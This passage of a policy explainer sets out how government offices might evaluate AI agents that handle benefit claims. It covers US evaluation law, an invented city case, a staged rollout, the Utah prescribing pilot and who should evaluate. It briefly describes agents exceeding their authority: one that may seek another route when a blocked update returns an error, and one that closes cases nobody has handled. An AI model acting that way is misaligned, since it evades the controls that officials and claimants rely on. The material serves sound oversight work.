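Independent audits are rarer. Ho and colleagues report that in January 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the department had appointed a chief AI officer and set up working groups but had no plan for carrying out its AI strategy, and its execution was inconsistent. Nobody appears to have published an audit of how Australian agencies apply the agent addendum, which is perhaps too new for one.

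### Does existing law already require more?

Ho and colleagues at Stanford University argue that existing public law already provides a mandate to evaluate AI continuously in the setting where an agency uses it, so the United States doesn't have to wait for new AI legislation. They also consider it risky to rely on memoranda such as M-25-21, because each new administration can withdraw them.

They argue that benchmarks, red-teaming (attempts to break a system), impact assessments and audits can describe an AI system but can't establish whether it caused an improvement, because none of them has a control group. For example, a medical tool may score well on diagnosis without patients becoming any healthier after a hospital adopts it.

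Ho and colleagues then point to three bodies of law that go further. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires federal agencies to set goals, measure results and report on them. The measures should be balanced, covering areas such as customer service and outcomes as well as efficiency. Agencies must also provide a basis for comparing results with their goals. Applied to an AI agent, this law would call for much the same baseline and workflow measures that the housing office needs.

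The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to list important questions about their programmes and plan studies to answer them. Official guidance on the act treats randomised trials as the best way to measure impact. Under procurement law, agencies can demand prototypes, set performance standards, inspect what they buy, and make suppliers keep evidence of quality. OMB guidance on buying AI requires contracts to allow regular independent evaluation.

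Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of an AI product. Accepting such a term for a high-impact system would conflict with a federal agency's own rules. Ho and colleagues want Congress and OMB to go further and make these clauses unenforceable.

They would match the method to the risk. Every AI project would have performance measures, riskier ones would have continuous quality checks through the contract, and the most important would go through rigorous pilots or randomised trials. A trial of generative AI in unemployment benefits, which two of them helped to run with Colorado's labour department, shows what such a trial can add. The tool helped staff establish the facts of claims. Reviewers liked it, and the results looked better than the department's historical figures, but it did not save time compared with a control group.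 A before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that it did. The tool may have made different reviewers' work more consistent, which could be valuable for claimants.

These laws have been in force for years, but agencies have hardly used them to evaluate AI, as Ho and colleagues document. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses that affected people's rights, yet its evaluation plan for 2025 doesn't mention AI. Neither do the latest plans from seven other agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Justice Department. The Department of Veterans Affairs mentions AI in its plan, but mainly proposes to study how widely staff adopt digital health tools.

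Performance measures have been little better. Customs and Border Protection uses a predictive system to pick out travellers and cargo for closer inspection. According to its official business case, the system beat every target, with measures covering uptime, the number of shipments examined and the value of drugs seized. None of the measures shows how often the system picks out the wrong people. If the housing office reported on its agent this way, it could exceed all its targets while sending out hundreds of incorrect awards.

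Agencies can also move their targets closer to their results. In 2023 the Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in 164 days on average, but took 218. Its later target was 215 days. The agency is using automation to reduce the backlog, but its performance plan hardly covers the accuracy of the automated tools. The plan includes overall rates of overpayment and underpayment, but these would not reveal whether a tool was making particular kinds of error. Because the law lets agencies set each measure separately, they can report faster processing and lower accuracy in different chapters without anyone comparing the two.

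Ho and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of money and independence. Fewer than five of the Treasury's more than 100,000 staff work full-time on evaluation. The central government unit that helped agencies run trials, which completed more than 120 evaluations from 2015 onwards, no longer exists. Agencies may also be reluctant to fund a study that could embarrass them, so Ho and colleagues want outside evaluators to do more of the work. Ho and colleagues have some interest in this conclusion because they direct or work in a research group that carries out such studies, but the gaps they describe are in the agencies' own published plans.

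Existing law seems to give federal agencies ample power to evaluate agents, but only a weak obligation to do so. The Evidence Act requires evaluation of "significant" programmes and largely lets agencies decide which ones are significant. Ho and colleagues propose presuming that high-impact AI always qualifies as significant. That would make the obligation much stronger without a new statute, though an agency could still avoid it by deciding that its agent was not high-impact.

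They also consider whether this kind of evaluation suits agents, whose behaviour changes with their surroundings. They say evaluators should keep checking, for as long as the agent runs, whether the whole workflow stays within set limits for things like accuracy, safety and recovery from errors. This is harder than scoring a fixed test, and the agency needs access to the supplier's logs to do it.

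The federal laws don't apply to state or city housing offices. A state agency can still run a proper trial if it has willing researchers and federal support, as one in Colorado did. An office that has neither can, like any customer, refuse to sign a contract that prevents it from testing what it buys.

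## What would a full assessment of one agent look like?

An office that has kept its right to test an agent still has to turn several test results into a decision. The case below shows how it might do so. The case and its numbers are invented.

Each month, a large city's benefits office receives 10,000 changes to claims, such as a new job or a higher rent. It wants an agent to read the evidence, work out the new award and update the record. So far the office has run the agent on 3,000 real changes without letting any update take effect, while officers reviewed its work as they would in normal service. The monthly figures are scaled up from those 3,000.

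### Four results and four decisions

The agent gets 95% of the changes right, so it would make 500 errors a month. Officers catch 60% of these and introduce none of their own, which leaves 200. When officers did all the work, they got 400 changes a month wrong. Halving the errors is a good reason to continue, but only with the officers' checks in place, because without them there would be 100 more errors a month than before the agent.

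The office also checked which claimants the remaining errors affected:

| Claimants | Changes a month | Errors under the old process | Errors with the agent and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need an interpreter | 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 120 (6%) |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 320 (4%) | 80 (1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 200 (2%) |

Claimants who need an interpreter would be worse off, so the office should leave their claims with officers for now. The office would also have 160 errors a month instead of 200, because officers would make 80 on those 2,000 claims and the agent and its reviewers would leave 80 on the rest.

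Next the office has to find out whether the cause is the agent or the officers who review its work. If officers catch 60% of errors in both groups, the agent must be getting 15% of the interpreter claims wrong and only 2.5% of the others. If officers instead miss every error in the interpreter claims, the agent is wrong in 6% of those and 4.75% of the others. In the first case the office needs a better agent or better translations, and in the second it needs officers who can check the original documents. It can tell the two cases apart by counting the agent's errors in each group before review.

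If 600 of the 3,000 test claims needed an interpreter, the 6% error rate is based on 36 errors and has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the true rate may be barely higher than the old 4%. The office should test more of these claims. Leaving them with officers in the meantime makes nobody worse off, but those claimants would still be four times as likely as everyone else to get a wrong award, so some of the staff time the agent saves should go to their claims.

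The agent did not exceed its authority in any of the 3,000 cases, but its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or ten a month. The office might tolerate ten unnecessary looks at a claimant's record, but not ten claims closed without authority. It should therefore remove the agent's permission to close claims and keep checking a sample of trajectories for lesser violations.

Finally, staff could reconstruct only 41 of 50 sampled actions. At that rate, nobody could fully explain about 1,800 of the month's 10,000 changes if a claimant or a tribunal asked, so the office should fix this before any change takes effect. Suppose all nine failures happened because the log recorded when the agent opened the income database but not what it found there. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends recording what an agent observes as well as its reasoning and tool use.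 Once the log includes what the agent observes, staff can try to reconstruct a new sample of 50 actions.

### What a combined score would hide

A manager who prefers one number to four could average the final accuracy (98%), the accuracy for claimants who need an interpreter (94%), the share of cases without a scope violation (100%) and the share of actions that staff could reconstruct (82%). The average is 93.5%, which seems like a passing score.

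A very different agent could get the same score. Suppose it is 98% accurate for both groups and staff can reconstruct everything it does, but it exceeds its authority in 22% of cases. Its average is also 93.5%. The first agent needs a better log and should handle a narrower group of claimants, while the second should not be connected to a live system.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because any average lets a good result make up for a bad one. The office should instead set a minimum for each measure before it sees the results. It can still use a score to rank agents that meet every minimum.

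### Five stages

Tests on invented claims could not have produced all four results. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports on an October 2025 workshop where the Brookings Institution, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, brought together over 40 experts. It concludes that benchmarks can't replace field testing in conditions close to real use, such as controlled pilots or monitored trials with real users. It also calls for monitoring after launch, since an agent's behaviour may shift as its surroundings change.

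The report summarises a discussion and presents no new experiments. Field tests seem to be rare in research on agents for social good. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a review of that research, found 30 papers that used simulations, 12 that used offline benchmarks and five that included a field study.

An office can get field evidence without taking a large risk by giving the agent more authority in stages. The conditions in this table are only examples:

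| Stage | Evidence | Conditions for moving on | Reasons to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | 500 past claims with checked answers, each run several times | No scope violations, and few enough errors for officers to handle | Repeated failures on one kind of claim |
| Shadow running | 3,000 live changes, with no effect on claimants | Fewer errors after review than the old process in every group the agent will serve, and 49 of 50 actions reconstructed | Any scope violation |
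| Approval of each action | Planted errors, time to a correct payment, successful appeals | For three months, officers catch at least 60% of planted errors and claimants wait no longer than before | Officers catch less than half of the planted errors, or the review queue keeps growing |
| Bounded action | A random tenth of completed actions | The agent makes fewer errors without review than the old process did | Any unauthorised payment, or an error that staff can't reverse within a day |
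| Expansion | The same evidence for each new group or kind of action | The same conditions, met again | A new model, tool, data source or law |

**Offline tests** are the cheapest stage, so the office should use them to look for the failures it most expects. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that the most likely failures differ between fields. For example, faulty reasoning may be the main problem in programming, while breaches of policy are a greater risk in a benefits office.

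**Shadow running** means running the agent on live cases without letting its output take effect, as the city did with its 3,000 changes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for finding out how often real cases differ from those in earlier tests, and whether the agent leaks private information in ordinary work. The software needs to return a simulated confirmation when it blocks an update, because an agent that sees an error message may look for another way to make the change.

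A shadow run can't show whether acting on a system's output would improve outcomes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a real shadow run of a predictive model, rather than an agent. The model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while officials went on distributing rental assistance in the usual way. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and the list overlapped little with the people the existing process targeted. The model had found people whom the current system was missing. But nobody on the list received help because of it, so the run couldn't show whether assistance would have kept them housed. The researchers planned a randomised trial to find out.

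**Approval of each action** is the first stage that affects claimants, and it can expose faults that shadow running misses. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that drafts replies and routes cases. Its designers meant it only to draft, but some of these actions automatically mark a case as closed in the ticketing system, so during a busy period the agent starts closing cases that nobody has dealt with. A shadow run that blocked every action would probably not have triggered the closures.

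This stage also shows whether officers review as well in daily work as they did in the test. A Colorado trial of an AI tool for unemployment claims suggests they may not. In that trial, described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), staff using the tool did better than the agency's historical figures but not better than a control group. This implies that staff without the tool also did better in the trial than staff usually did, perhaps because they had more time or knew that someone was watching. The invented officers' 60% detection rate could fall for similar reasons once the agent is in service. Magesh and colleagues recommend introducing such tools gradually because even a careful test environment can't anticipate everything.

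Staff may also stop using a tool that tested well. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that helps caseworkers with benefit rules. In a randomised trial it improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, but in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, usage tended to decline.

**Bounded action** lets the agent make some changes without approval, within fixed limits. Since no one will review these changes, the office has to judge the agent by its errors before review. Across all claims the agent fails this test, with 500 errors against 400, but it may still pass for particular kinds of change. Suppose the office receives 1,500 changes of address a month, and the agent gets 0.5% of them wrong, compared with 2% for officers. The office could let the agent handle only these, up to 50 a day. It would then make about one error every four days, and a fault that made every update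 wrong would affect at most 50 people a day.

**Expansion** repeats the process for each new power. The Canadian guide advises departments to start with read-only access and add the ability to send or update only for the step that needs it. Good results with addresses do not show that an agent can handle rent changes, which need more judgement. If the office adds one power at a time, it can also tell which one caused any new problem.

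### A staged rollout in Utah

Utah is trying a similar approach with an agent from a private company, Doctronic. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which the agent can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes. According to Healthesystems, a doctor reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later checks a random 10%.

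Fortune gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each category of medication, rather than 250 patients in total. A total of 250 patients might include hardly any who take the less common drugs, and the agent could then start renewing those drugs with almost no evidence that it can do so correctly. The city's office has the same problem with claimants who need an interpreter, so it should set a minimum number of test cases for each group.

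After five months the pilot was still in its first phase. The agent had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If both rates held for the next 1,000 patients, with one request each, the agent would approve 720 renewals. Doctors would disagree with about 65 of them, but only after the prescriptions had gone out. Not every disagreement means a patient is in danger, but the decision to move to the next phase and remove a safeguard should depend on the error rate as well as the number of patients treated.

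Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that a doctor still reviewed every recommendation. This reply is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it doesn't help decide whether the second should begin.

### When to test again

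A result applies to the agent as it was on the day of the test. The Canadian guide tells departments to reassess the risks if the law changes or if an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. It also tells them to pause an agent whose owner leaves, unless somebody else has taken over responsibility.

The office doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. A new permission mainly requires new scope tests, and a new benefit rate mainly requires a new answer key. A new model version can change any part of the agent's behavior, so the office should put it through offline tests and a shadow run before it replaces the old one. The office should also test its reviewers again, even if the new model is more accurate, because they may pay less attention to an agent that is usually right.

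Suppliers may release new versions often, and marking 3,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 500 hours. A faster method is to store the shadow cases, run both versions on them, and read only the cases where the results or steps differ. If 150 cases differ, this takes 25 hours. Some differences will be due to chance, since an agent may handle the same case differently each time. The office can estimate how many by running the old version twice. It should also add recent cases regularly, or the stored ones will stop resembling its current work.

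Performance can slip even if nobody changes the agent, for example when employers start using a new style of payslip. The Canadian guide suggests occasionally having experts do the agent's tasks by hand and comparing their results with the agent's. The comparison may show that the agent or the staff need retraining.

### Can a small agency afford this?

Tabassi and colleagues accept that field tests are expensive and that this limits who can run them. A town that receives 400 changes a month would need seven and a half months to collect 3,000 shadow cases. If its officers normally spend 20 minutes on each change, marking those cases would take as long as nearly four months of their usual work.

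Because the town has fewer claimants, a smaller test might keep its total harm similar to the city's, but each claimant would face 25 times the risk. If the agent handled 120 test cases without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.5%. In the town, that rate would mean ten violations a month, the same number as in the city. The higher risk may be acceptable for changes of address, but not where a violation could make someone lose her home.

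It would be better for towns to share the work. Ten towns that used the same agent with the same settings could each contribute 300 cases. The Canadian guide advises departments to check whether the government already has a suitable agent, and to use shared approaches where they can. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a shared testing service called FRAME, in which panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. FRAME records whether they use the AI's advice, override it or go back to their old way of working. Organisations can use the service to compare systems without building all of their own tests. FRAME is designed for areas such as education, media and consumer services, so towns would need a version for benefits.

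Each town has to run some of the tests itself, because account settings, records and complaints procedures differ between towns. These tests are among the quicker ones. If reconstructing one action takes an hour, a sample of 50 takes 50 hours.

A town that still can't afford the later stages can stay at an earlier one. It could use the agent only to draft updates for officers to approve. If even that costs more than it saves, with testing included, the agent is too expensive for the town at present.

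### Delay also harms claimants

If the city left interpreter claims with officers and used the agent for the rest, it would make 160 errors a month instead of 400, so delaying this change by three months would lead to 720 avoidable wrong awards. Slow decisions also harm applicants. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that for much of 2020, over a third of applicants for US unemployment insurance waited more than a month for their benefits.

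The office knows how much harm delay does only because it tested the agent. Before the shadow run, for all the office knew, the agent might have made things worse for claimants in general, as it did for those who need an interpreter.

The objection does show that some tests aren't worth the wait. The city could extend its shadow run from 3,000 cases to 30,000, which would lower the highest plausible number of scope violations from ten a month to one. But at 10,000 changes a month, the extra 27,000 cases would take nearly three months to collect, and almost 650 avoidable errors would occur in that time. At the next stage an officer approves every change, so she would have a chance to stop many of the serious violations. The office should start that stage and keep collecting evidence while it runs.

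The faulty log is a harder problem. If the supplier needs two weeks to fix it, waiting would lead to about 120 avoidable errors. As a stopgap, officers could save a copy of the income record whenever they approve a change. The office could then start on time and still explain its decisions, though each claim would take perhaps a minute longer.

Ho and colleagues, in their article on the law of evaluation, also argue that testing may speed up adoption in the long run. Clear objectives make it easier to see which products work, so suppliers have to compete on results instead of marketing. This seems plausible, but they don't measure the effect.

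### Officials are rarely tested this hard

People make many mistakes too, and offices often don't count them. *Evaluation as Due Process* reports that in 2023, officials handled nearly half of US food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. Magesh and colleagues call 44% of denials incorrect. If they are using the same measure, "incorrect" is too strong, because an applicant who received inadequate notice may still have been ineligible.

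Ho and colleagues argue that an AI system should be compared with existing practice, since people aren't free of errors or bias either. An office that demanded perfection would reject an agent that could halve its errors. The city can make this comparison because it also measured the old process.

The comparison should cover more than accuracy. Staff could try to reconstruct 50 decisions that officers made without the agent. If they could reconstruct only 30, the agent's 41 would be an improvement, and the office should fix both sets of records. Some agencies already check their officials' decisions regularly. In US unemployment insurance, federal and state teams review a random sample of eligibility decisions every quarter, according to Magesh and colleagues. An office with a review like this could add the agent's decisions to it at little extra cost.

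The city still has good reasons to test the agent harder than any one official. An officer who handles 300 changes a month and misapplies a rule that affects 1% of them will make three errors. An agent that misapplies the same rule across the city's 10,000 changes will make 100. Officers also don't all make the same mistake, so a colleague may notice an error. And a supplier can replace the agent overnight with a new version, which would then handle every change.

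### Who should evaluate the agent

The supplier can run many of the offline tests, but the agency has to run the later stages. Both may want the agent to succeed, especially if a senior official has already promised savings. Someone else should check the results, and an official who has promised savings should not decide whether the agent moves to the next stage.

The Utah pilot illustrates the problem, because Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals behind the published results. They agreed with 91% of the renewals recommended in the pilot. Before those results came out, the company had said that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune. The two figures may measure different things. The doctors had a reason to be generous and still produced the lower figure, which makes it more credible. But outsiders can't tell how strictly they judged, and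 the state has begun an independent review.

Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on auditors of polluting firms in India as evidence that independent audits are more truthful. They suggest that agencies could require suppliers to hire third-party evaluators. But an evaluator who depends on a supplier for future work has a reason to please it, so the agency should choose the evaluator even if the supplier pays.

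Having evaluators with different points of view also helps. Ho and colleagues describe a pilot by NIST, the US standards institute, in which testers tried out seven AI applications and experts separately reviewed the results. Testers rated one application's risk of invalid output at 5.0 out of 10, while experts rated it at 3.6. For another application, the experts saw more risk than the testers did. In the city, officers might think a letter is clear when claimants who need an interpreter can't follow it, so the evaluation should include both groups.

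Independent evaluators need a steady income. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can support them. Ho and colleagues propose a dedicated fund and a non-profit modelled on MDRC, which was set up in the 1970s with money from the Ford Foundation and federal agencies to run rigorous trials of social programmes. They also suggest bringing academics into government on temporary assignments. A central government could instead charge suppliers a fee and assign the evaluators itself, so that suppliers would pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. The government would still have to resist pressure to favour its own projects.

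### What to publish

The office should publish its conditions for each stage before testing begins, so that nobody can lower them quietly after a disappointing result. Afterwards it should publish at least:

- the version of the model, its permissions, and the dates of the tests
- the number of cases and errors, before and after review, for each group of claimants
- the same figures for the old process
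- every scope violation and how serious it was
- how many actions staff could reconstruct and reverse
- who carried out the evaluation and who paid for it
- any condition that the office waived, and why

The office should also be careful about what it claims. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* argues that a benchmark result supports a claim about task performance and shouldn't be used as evidence that a community benefits. The city could fairly announce that its agent got 95% of 3,000 test changes right. It would need the figures for errors after review to announce that claimants are better off, and it would have to add that one group did worse.

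Some details should stay private. A list of the checks the agent skips would help people commit fraud, and figures for a very small group could identify its members. The office can give these details to an auditor and publish a summary.

The office should also publish failures, including agents it rejected after shadow running. Other offices considering the same product could then look for the same problem before buying it. Suppliers may object, so the office should secure the right to publish when it signs the contract.
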